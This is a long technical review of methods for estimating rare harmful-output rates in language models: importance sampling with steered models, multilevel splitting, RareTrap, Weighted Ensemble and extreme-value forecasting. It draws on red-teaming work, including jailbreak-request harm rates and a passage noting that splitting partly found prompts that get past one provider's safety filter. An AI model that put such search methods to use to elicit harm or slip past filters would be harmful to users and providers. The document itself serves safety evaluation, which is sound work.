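In 500 draws, the evaluator will see about 250 direct answers and, with 99.95% probability, no stories. The estimate is then about 250 × 0.00004 / 500 = 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. The usual measures of quality all look excellent despite this error. The standard error calculated from the sample is about 0.0000009, and the ESS is about 250 because all the observed failures have equal weights.

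The variance formula, which includes the unseen stories, gives a true standard error of about 0.0036, or 4,000 times the calculated one. Nearly all of this error comes from the one test in 2,000 that includes a story and returns about 0.16. The estimate is unbiased because the proposal covers every failure, as the identity requires, but an evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly see no story and calculate a standard error that is far too small.

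Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a formula for how many draws are enough. If $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the real distribution of failures, the number is roughly

$$e^{K}, \qquad K = \sum_z p_{\text{fail}}(z) \log \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(z)}{q(z)},$$

where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, a fifth of real failures are direct answers and four fifths are stories, so $K$ is about 10.7 and the formula gives about 44,000 draws. A sample of that size would still miss the stories 96% of the time. The formula is accurate when the logarithm of the ratio is close to its average for nearly all failures, but here it has two very different values.

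Beh and colleagues prove a condition that also applies in cases like this one. In the limit, the estimate comes close to the truth if and only if $n$ is much larger than $p_{\text{fail}}(z)/q(z)$ for nearly all real failures. For stories, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.000001, or 800,000. Under plain sampling, the ratio is $1/F$ = 10,000 for every failure, so this proposal needs 80 times as many samples as plain sampling. They also prove that observing many failures doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, as the 250 direct answers illustrate.

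Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance can't serve as a general test of whether the sample is large enough. For any tolerance, the test will probably pass by some fixed sample size, however difficult the problem is. They propose checking the average share of the total weight that belongs to the largest single weight, but they also give an example in which this check fails. If the proposal chooses evenly among a million outcomes, one of which has half of the real probability while the others share the rest equally, a thousand draws will almost certainly miss that outcome. All the observed weights are then equal, so the check passes.

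A plain sample can expose the error because it doesn't depend on the proposal. In the example, 50,000 plain responses would include about one direct answer and four stories. With five failures, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is about 0.00003, which is above the importance-sampling estimate of 0.00002. This check takes 100 times as many responses as the original test and would be impractical for much rarer failures.

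Even with a poor proposal, importance sampling gives a valid lower bound on $F$. The estimate is never negative and its average is at most $F$, so it is at least $20F$ in at most 5% of tests. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower bound with at least 95% confidence, which is 0.000001 in the example. A similar upper bound requires an assumption about the failures that the proposal rarely produces.

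### Sampling over prompts

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), use importance sampling to estimate how often random prompts make a model output a particular target token under greedy decoding. The target tokens are harmless stand-ins for rare failures, used because a large enough plain random sample can establish how often each one appears.

The tests used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions. These included hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, random English words, and a fixed template with random words in the gaps. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, random prompts and chose up to 256 target tokens with true rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The methods under test could use only about 2^16, or 65,536, runs of the model per token. At a rate of 10^-7, a plain sample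 of that size would find a failure less than 1% of the time. (Even the "true" rates are uncertain at the rare end, since a token with a rate of 10^-9 would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.)

Both of their importance samplers favour prompts that raise the target token's logit, the score that the model computes for a token before turning scores into probabilities. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the prompt separately. If $p_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the proposal uses

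$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T},$$

where $s_i(v)$ is the average effect of that token on the target's logit, estimated from gradients, and $T$ is a temperature. With $T$ = 1, a token whose score is 2 points higher than another's gains a factor of about 7.4 over it. The scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores, so the method updates both over 256 batches of 256 prompts.

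ITGIS can't represent combinations. If the target token appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, no separate adjustment to each position will capture that. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead scores the whole prompt, using the target's logit $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

MHIS draws from this distribution approximately with the Metropolis–Hastings random walk, using gradients to choose promising replacement tokens, in a way adapted from the jailbreak search GCG. It discards the first third of the walk, which may still depend on the starting point. The proposal also has an unknown normalising constant, which MHIS estimates from the same prompts. The final estimate is then a ratio of two sums:

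$$\hat F = \frac{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x_j) = t\}}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}},$$

where $M(x_j)$ is the token that the model outputs. Prompts with a low logit have the largest weights in the denominator but are rare in the walk, so an estimate from a short walk could be too high. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error came from other steps.

Their two other methods run the model on ordinary random prompts, fit a probability distribution to its internal activations or logits, and extrapolate to the rare event. They can therefore produce an estimate without finding a single prompt that produces the target token. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one and treats that gap as roughly normally distributed. If the average gap is 10 and its standard deviation is 2, the target token has the highest logit only when the gap is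 five standard deviations below average, which has a probability of about 3 × 10^-7.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each vector of final activations into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, and treats the two as independent. It can therefore pair every first part with every remainder, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Suppose the target token requires an extreme value in both parts, and each extreme value has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The real samples will include about six or seven extreme values of each part but probably none of both together, while the synthetic samples will include about 43. This gives a good estimate of the true rate of 10^-8 if the two parts are independent, but the estimate is wrong if they never take extreme values together, because the true rate is then zero. Larger samples improved QLD only up to a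 point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption.

They scored each estimate $\hat F$ against the true rate $F$ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{F}{\hat F} - \ln\frac{F}{\hat F} - 1.$$

An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. Because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, they first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true rates. These are the average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better and "best constant" means giving the same answer for every token:

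| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers did better on average than both extrapolation methods. ITGIS became less accurate as the models grew, probably because interactions between tokens mattered more. MHIS overtook it as a result. The ranking also varied by distribution. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the template with gaps, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS, but ITGIS did better on Spanish text.

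None of the methods was very accurate. Wu and Hilton also measured the squared error of the logarithm, and MHIS had the lowest average for the four-layer model, at 2.81. This means its estimates were typically off by a factor of about five in either direction, compared with a factor of about 14 for the best constant estimate.

### Training against an estimate

Wu and Hilton want to estimate failure rates partly for use in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, a developer can lower it by gradient descent. With importance sampling, only prompts that cause a failure contribute to the estimate, so lowering it means finding those prompts and training the model on them, which is essentially adversarial training. In this sense, adversarial training is a special case of minimising an estimated failure rate, where the estimate comes from a search for failures.

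Extrapolation from activations can return a positive estimate before anyone has found a failure, so a developer could train against failures that no search can find, such as those in the SHA-256 example. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives this as a reason to prefer the approach even though it did worse in the tests. This is a good reason, but training against an inaccurate estimate may lower the estimate without making the failure any rarer. With QLD, for example, training could do this by changing how the two parts depend on each other. Wu and Hilton didn't test any of their estimates as a training objective.

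An evaluator can turn any method of finding harmful prompts into an importance sampler by calculating how likely the method was to produce each prompt and how likely that prompt is under the real prompt distribution. Most published attacks don't provide these probabilities, so their success rates can't be converted into failure rates.

The experiments had two main limits. Every prompt consisted of independently drawn tokens, which makes the weights easy to calculate but looks nothing like what people write. Every failure was also a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton suggest using another generative model as the prompt distribution, and note that a one-token output can carry more meaning if it is a judge's verdict on a long response. Both extensions would make failures harder to search for.

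### Sampling over responses

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a fixed prompt produces a harmful response. Their proposal distribution is a less safe version of the same model, created by activation steering, which requires no training. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find a direction associated with refusing, and weaken the activations along it while the model writes. The steered model refuses less often, so its harmful responses get small weights to correct for this.

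The weight of a response is a product over its tokens:

$$w(y) = \prod_{k} \frac{p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{q(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the response up to that point. Yang and colleagues note that small differences at each step can build up over a long response. If the target model gives every token only 10% less probability than the steered model does, the weight of a 200-token response is 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^-10. If it gives every token 10% more, the weight is about 190 million.

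Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the weights under control. One is mixing. At each token, the proposal combines the steered model's probabilities with the target's:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steered}} + \alpha\,p.$$

Since $q_{\text{mix}}$ is never less than $\alpha p$, no token can multiply the weight by more than $1/\alpha$. The other method is to switch to the original model after a set number of tokens and let it write the rest of the response. The two probabilities are equal from then on, so the weight stops changing. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a switch after 10 tokens, no weight can exceed $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Switching suits harmful responses because a model that has started to comply will often continue.

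Limiting the weights makes large overestimates less extreme, but it doesn't ensure the sample includes every kind of harm. In the example with direct answers and stories, suppose the evaluator sampled half of the responses from the target model. No weight could then exceed 2, but a sample of 500 responses would still have only about a 2% chance of including a story.

There are three settings to choose: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but it also makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues choose with the cross-entropy method. They generate responses under many random settings, give each harmful response its importance weight, and select the setting $\phi$ that maximises

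$$\sum_i w(y_i)\,h(y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This favours a proposal that gives high probability to the harmful responses the original model is most likely to write. They made the selection using a tenth of the requests and then applied the same setting to all of them. The selected proposal had a lower error than versions with other steering strengths on every model tested. However, the sum includes only harmful responses that some version of the steered model has already produced, so the selection can't correct for a kind of harm that steering never leads to.

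### How accurate the steered estimates are

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five models as in their repeated-sampling experiment. They compared estimates from up to 1,000 steered responses per request with those from 10,000 plain responses. Importance sampling reached a given accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate a harm probability of around 1 in 10,000. With 500 steered responses per request, they found many more requests with a harm probability above zero than with 1,000 plain responses. The method reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of responses, because calculating the weights requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model.

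The check is least informative for the rarest harm. At a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 responses contains no harmful ones 37% of the time. The comparison left out all requests whose plain sample contained no harmful responses, which were 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4. For one request to Phi-4, the importance-sampling estimate was 5 × 10^-12. Confirming an estimate that small would take hundreds of billions of plain responses, so it could easily be far too low.

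Angell and colleagues also used the method on harmless questions to estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). For each trait, they used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of a made-up octopus species. They steered the models towards the trait, and a language model judged whether each response showed it and made sense. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped most with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

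Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got worse results when they ran Angell and colleagues' method as a comparison for their own. They used Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 responses per estimate and repeated each test five times:

| Type of request | Harm rate in 10,000 plain responses | Average estimate | Harmful share of proposal's responses | ESS |
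|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% | 5.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% | 4.7 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% | 1.0 |

In the first two rows, the proposal gave harmful responses less often than the original model did, although it is meant to give them more often. Sampling 1,024 responses from the original model would have worked better. The cause may be how Liu and colleagues tuned the proposal, so the results are weak evidence against a well-tuned version of the method. They do show that tuning can fail, and the low ESS was a clear warning sign here.

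The warning was missing in another of their tests, which measured how often a small story-writing model produced a toxic story from an innocent opening. A plain sample of about a million stories put the rate at 0.0000124. With the steered proposal, 45% of stories were toxic and the ESS was 747. The estimates from 40 runs averaged 0.0000167, which was fairly close, but they varied by 0.0000372 from run to run, more than twice their average. Anyone who ran the test once and looked at the ESS would have trusted the result far too much.

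Changing the definition of harm can also cause under-coverage. For a different story opening, Liu and colleagues built the proposal for stories above a high toxicity score, and its estimate was within about 3% of the one from plain sampling. When they reused the same samples with a lower cut-off, which counted milder stories too, the estimate was 58% too low because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. An evaluator who changes the judge or its threshold should therefore build a new proposal.

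Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights because the evaluator has to change its activations, so an outside evaluator with only a chat interface can't use it. It also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, both to steer the model and to select a proposal. Yang and colleagues point out that finding these examples can itself be a rare-event problem.

Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples by changing the model's weights instead of its activations. They use gradients to push the model towards the event, guided by a smooth score that can improve before the event has ever occurred. They limit how far the model moves, and tighten that limit when the ESS falls. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using events simple enough to have reliable reference probabilities. For events in one family with probabilities between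 10^-9 and 10^-7, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events below 10^-7 were within a factor of about 16 of the reference. This is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether a model update has halved the rate of harm.

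## Splitting a rare failure into more common steps

Importance sampling works only if the evaluator already has a proposal distribution that produces failures. Multilevel splitting starts from ordinary samples and approaches the failures in stages. It replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones, each of which the evaluator can estimate from a modest number of samples. Engineers have used a version called subset simulation since 2001.

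Let $s(z)$ be a severity score for the sample $z$, with thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$. If reaching $L_K$ counts as a failure, then

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

A typical run goes like this:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the prompt distribution, collect a response to each and score its severity.
2. Keep the 100 most severe. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold.
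3. Make small random changes to the survivors until there are 1,000 prompts again, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new set, and stop once at least 10% of a set fails outright.
5. Multiply the shares.

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, and 80 counts as a failure:

| Score reached | Share of the current set | Running probability |
|---|---|---|
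| 30 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 45 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 60 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 72 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 80 (failure) | 20% | 0.00002 |

The survivors carry over, so each later set needs only 900 new responses, and the whole run takes 4,600. A plain sample of 4,600 responses would contain no failures 91% of the time. If the draws within each set were independent, the typical error would be about 20% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need 1.25 million draws to be as accurate. The real error is larger because prompts descended from the same survivor resemble one another.

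Step 3 uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to sample from the original distribution restricted to prompts above the threshold, so the samples need no importance weights.

### When harm gives no warning

Splitting needs a graded score that rises as prompts get closer to causing a failure. The random changes made to prompts must also mix well, meaning they carry prompts across the whole region above the threshold and don't leave them close to the survivors they started from.

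A judge that returns only 0 or 1 gives the method no intermediate scores to work through. If one prompt in 50,000 fails, the first 1,000 prompts will almost certainly all score 0. The threshold is then 0, so every change passes. The next set is just another ordinary sample, though the evaluator will at least notice that the run is making no progress.

A run can also finish normally and give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose failures with a total probability of 0.00002 have milder forms around them, as in the table, while others with a total probability of 0.00008 appear suddenly, among prompts that score 0. The first 1,000 prompts miss all the sudden failures 92% of the time. Later changes to the prompts will almost never reach one, because the prompts near it score below the threshold. The run then returns about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 8% of runs, the first set includes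 a sudden failure, which is kept in every round. Its copies soon make up a tenth of the set, and the final estimate is about 0.001, ten times the true rate.

One remedy is a better score. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a smoothly varying proxy when the property of interest is zero for nearly all outputs. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade score with one that measures how close a sample's learned representation is to a failure region. On misclassified handwritten digits, this made the average error 400 to 500 times smaller than with traditional subset simulation. On jailbreaks, the estimates differed from reference values by an average of 2.6% when at least one query in a thousand was an attack. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so this doesn't show that the estimates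 were accurate to within 2.6%.

### Splitting in activation space

Changing a prompt slightly is difficult because swapping a single word can change the response completely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead change the model's internal activations, which can vary smoothly. Their task, set by Wu and Hilton, is to estimate how often random prompts make a small model output a particular token.

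Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), runs the model on ordinary random prompts and fits a probability distribution to the final-layer activations. It then samples activations from this distribution. For a target token $t$, the score of an activation $u$ is

$$s(u) = z_t(u) - \max_{j \ne t} z_j(u),$$

where $z_j(u)$ is the logit of token $j$. The model outputs the target once the score passes 0. An activation with a score of −3 is closer to that point than one with −8, so the thresholds have something to climb even when no sampled prompt has ever produced the token.

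Each proposed change combines random noise with a small step towards more typical activations, and GA-AMLS rejects the change if the score drops below the threshold. In tuning, the best versions with purely random steps had a median loss 2.1 times higher, despite taking twice as many steps.

The weak point of GA-AMLS is the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more common than a normal distribution does. Switching to a normal distribution raised the median tuning loss by a factor of 5.1, so the estimates depend heavily on what is assumed about the tail, where there are few real samples. They traced some of the largest underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal prompts, to a poor fit in that tail. The distribution also treats the rescaled coordinates of the activations as independent. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the earlier method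 that recombines two parts of each activation, has a similar weakness, which Parulekar and Liu acknowledge they haven't removed. GA-AMLS may also count activations that no actual prompt produces.

They object to the curve that Wu and Hilton used to adjust each method's estimates before scoring. Someone testing a real model couldn't fit such a curve because they don't know the true rates. Without the curve, a single estimate of zero makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, because the loss divides by the estimate. Squared error on a logarithmic scale also becomes infinite. Zeros are common, since the two importance samplers often find no prompt that produces the rarest tokens.

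Parulekar and Liu's own loss still compares estimates with the true rates, but it leaves the estimates as they are. For a true rate $F$ and an estimate $\hat F$, it is

$$F^{\alpha-2}\int_F^{\hat F}(t-F)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss is about 3.0 whether an estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low. With $\alpha = 2$, the loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito, and it is nearly five times as large for a tenfold underestimate as for a tenfold overestimate. At the setting Parulekar and Liu use with $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate of zero for a true rate of one in a billion gives a loss of about 30.

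The ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS beat all three earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, QLD beat GA-AMLS. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which protects it from the heavy penalty for estimates that are too low. Parulekar and Liu conclude that QLD might suit a cautious audit for catastrophic risks, while GA-AMLS suits a developer for whom false alarms are a serious problem. A cautious developer could also multiply the GA-AMLS estimates by a safety factor, which would at least make the caution explicit.

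The factor might have to be large. GA-AMLS estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's, but their errors varied more from token to token. All the results come from models with at most four layers and failures that consist of one token.

### RareTrap

Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to whole responses from much larger models. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the text that goes in and comes out. It begins with a list $z$ of 200 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and turns the list into 40 points in the embedding space of a second language model, the surrogate:

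$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell z, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, 40.$$

Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings. The matrix $Q$ spreads the 200 numbers over the embedding space, and $R_\ell$ rotates them differently for each position in the prompt. RareTrap draws $Q$ and $R_\ell$ at random once and keeps them fixed. It replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the artificial prompt to the target model. Step 3 can then make small random changes to $z$, even though the prompt is made of discrete tokens.

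RareTrap tested for wasteful output, not dangerous content. One failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The other was extreme repetition, measured by

$$r = 1 - D_2 D_3 D_4,$$

where $D_n$ is the share of $n$-token sequences in the response that are distinct. A response failed if $r$ was at least 0.99, which happens, for instance, when only about a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct. These are the estimates for ten open models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate:

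| Model | 20,000 tokens or more | Extreme repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.385 | 0.445 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.160 | 0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.001 | 0.057 |

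The minimum of 200 evaluations that Eshra and colleagues give for RareTrap applies only to common failures. Each run starts with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them fail, the run stops and reports the plain Monte Carlo estimate, without splitting. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. The others took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

A test of Qwen3-14B, with the model as its own surrogate, shows how splitting works when severity is measured by response length. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 440 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set had at least 645. In the third set, 33.1% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or about 0.0033. Splitting worked despite the sudden jump from 645 tokens to 20,000 because moderately long responses came from prompts close to those on which the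 model never stopped. These tests don't show whether prompts that produce mildly harmful responses are similarly close to prompts that produce dangerous ones.

Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times on each of two long-output tests and two repetition tests, and compared the results with plain sampling. In all four tests, the average of the five runs was inside the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, as were most individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons and say they haven't validated much smaller estimates.

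Ties between scores can bias the estimates. If 30% of a set reaches the threshold because many responses have the same length, RareTrap still multiplies by 10%, which makes the result too low by a factor of three. Ties caused a more serious problem in a sensitivity test on Qwen3-14B that used 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200. The threshold was 275 tokens at two levels in a row, so the second level made no progress, and the run ended without an estimate after 5,500 evaluations.

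Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models for long output. They estimated the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens at 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that hit the limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen no text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude but only about 30% by the fourth level, so splitting was partly finding prompts that get past the filter.

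### Splitting unfinished responses

For one fixed prompt, an evaluator can split the response into stages as the model writes it. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble, a method that physicists introduced in 1996. The model starts many responses in parallel, each with an equal share of the total probability. At set points, the method groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the failure, gives each group about the same number of copies, and divides the group's probability among its copies.

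Suppose one of 100 unfinished responses looks dangerous and the other 99 look harmless. The method makes 50 copies of the dangerous one, each with a weight of 0.0002, and draws 50 responses from the other 99, each with a weight of 0.0198. The original model then continues all 100. The copies soon diverge because the model draws new tokens at random, so the method doesn't need Metropolis–Hastings steps. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end up harmful. It is unbiased however the evaluator groups the responses, but poor groupings make it very noisy.

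A harm score is a poor guide early in generation because a response that will turn harmful may still look harmless. Liu and colleagues therefore group the early text by the model's internal activations and switch to the harm score later.

They compared their method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies to language models. Ordinary SMC also grows many responses in parallel and copies the promising ones. The twist is a learned function $\psi$ that estimates the chance that an unfinished response will end in the target event. It changes how the model picks the next token:

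$$q(y_k \mid y_{<k}) \propto p(y_k \mid y_{<k})\,\psi(y_{\le k}).$$

Suppose the next token is either A, with probability 0.9, or B, with probability 0.1, and the chance of harm is 0.001 after A and 0.091 after B. With an exact twist, the sampler picks B 91% of the time, which is how often B occurs among harmful responses. A learned twist is approximate, so the method corrects for it with importance weights. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that learning is difficult when the original model rarely produces the target. Twists are therefore hardest to learn for the rarest failures. Intermediate levels may help, since milder events supply more examples. Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng (August 2026) combined levels with twists in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events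 Estimation in Language Models*.

Liu and colleagues tested the 2024 version on the toxic-story task from the previous section, where a large plain sample had put the rate at 0.0000124. Each of the 40 runs used 14,336 samples:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 0.0000137 | 0.0000431 | 12.5% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 0.0000214 | 0.0000700 | 91.2% |
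| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 0.0000186 | 0.0000479 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then harm score | 0.0000129 | 0.0000200 | 2.9% |

Calculation shows that a plain sample of the same size would return zero 84% of the time and that its estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.0000294. Twisted SMC and the version guided only by the harm score returned far fewer zeros than that, but their estimates varied more. The best version, which used activations from the fourth layer, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that used the third layer was no more efficient than plain sampling.

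On jailbreak requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run, Weighted Ensemble's estimates were closer than twisted SMC's to the plain-sampling rates in all three categories. For hate and harassment, the plain-sampling rate was 3.8%, while Weighted Ensemble estimated 3.2% and twisted SMC estimated 0.8%. But only 2.3% of the responses Weighted Ensemble generated in that category were harmful, a smaller share than plain sampling would produce, so splitting did not make harmful responses more common there.

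Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes, because all its text comes from the original model. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off and reused the old samples, estimates from the three versions that combined activations with the harm score were within about 2% of the plain-sampling rate, while twisted SMC's estimate was 61% too low.

### Raising the pressure gradually

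Dorman and colleagues also move towards rare responses in stages, but they do it without fixed thresholds. For a property $\phi(y)$ of the response, they sample from a tilted distribution,

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)},$$

and increase the size of $\lambda$ step by step. A negative $\lambda$ favours responses with a high $\phi$. To propose a change, they cut the current response at a random point and let the model write a new ending. With $\lambda = -1$, the sampler accepts any ending that raises $\phi$, but a drop of 3 has only a 5% chance of acceptance. Since the model itself writes the new endings, its token probabilities cancel out of this rule. The method can therefore work through an ordinary interface, provided the interface lets users continue an unfinished response.

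*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, estimating how often its text becomes very hard to read. It measures this with a standard readability index based on word and sentence length. It combines samples from all the values of $\lambda$ and reweights them to recover the original distribution. This gives much narrower confidence intervals in the tail than 4.2 million plain responses, for about the same number of generated tokens. Dorman (2026), in slides with the same title, puts the improvement over direct sampling at a factor of 100 million. In the far tail, though, there are no plain samples to check the estimates against.

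Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each chain of samples and any setting of $\lambda$ at which separate chains still disagreed. Doubling the length of the chains then changed some of the tail estimates by nearly 100%, so the team regards those estimates as reliable only to an order of magnitude.

The samples also revealed a weakness in the score. Many of the responses with the highest reading difficulty were nonsense in which the model repeated a syllable dozens of times. They scored high because the index counts a very long string of letters as a very long word.

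## Predicting the worst of many prompts from a small sample

Importance sampling and splitting work by producing failures. An evaluator can instead forecast failures that have never occurred by measuring how close ordinary prompts come to causing harm and extending the trend. Forecasting has a practical advantage, according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation. The forecast depends on an assumption about the unsampled part of the tail.

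### Why the largest value grows

Suppose an evaluator measures the harm probability of 100 prompts and then of 900 more from the same distribution. The highest value can't fall, and if there are no ties, it has a 90% chance of rising, because each of the 1,000 prompts is equally likely to have the highest value and 900 of them are new.

How far the maximum rises depends on the shape of the tail. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, a standard result is that for many distributions, the largest of $n$ independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches one of three distributions as $n$ grows. The limit is the Gumbel distribution for tails that thin out about as fast as an exponential or normal curve, the Fréchet for heavier tails, and the Weibull for many tails with a fixed upper bound.

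The Gumbel case is convenient for forecasting. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of values above $\psi$, a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$ has

$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

for large $\psi$. The logarithm of $S$ is then a straight line in $\psi$, and two points on a line determine the rest of it.

For other distributions in the Gumbel family, the line is only an approximation, which improves further into the tail. In a standard normal distribution, the one-in-100 value is 2.33 and the one-in-1,000 value is 3.09. A line through these points puts the one-in-100,000 value at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26.

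### A straight line through the ten largest scores

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, convert each prompt's harm probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, one in 10,000 has −2.2, and 0.5 has 0.4. The score has no upper limit, but every score converts back to a probability below 1, so the forecast is always a valid probability.

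They expect a Gumbel tail on this scale because of an analogy with training. The logarithm of a language model's loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used to train it. Choosing the most harmful of $n$ prompts is also a form of optimisation, and a larger $n$ is like more training steps. The analogy makes a straight line plausible here too, but it still has to be tested.

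The evaluator ranks the scores of $m$ prompts and treats the $i$-th highest as the score that a share $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts exceed. Least-squares regression on the ten highest then gives the line

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. To find the score $Q_\psi(n)$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, set $S$ to $1/n$:

$$-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

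Jones and colleagues print $\log n - b$ in the last formula, which doesn't follow from their line. Schwarzer and Niekum give it with the plus sign. Undoing the score gives the harm probability of the one-in-$n$ prompt:

$$-\log Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

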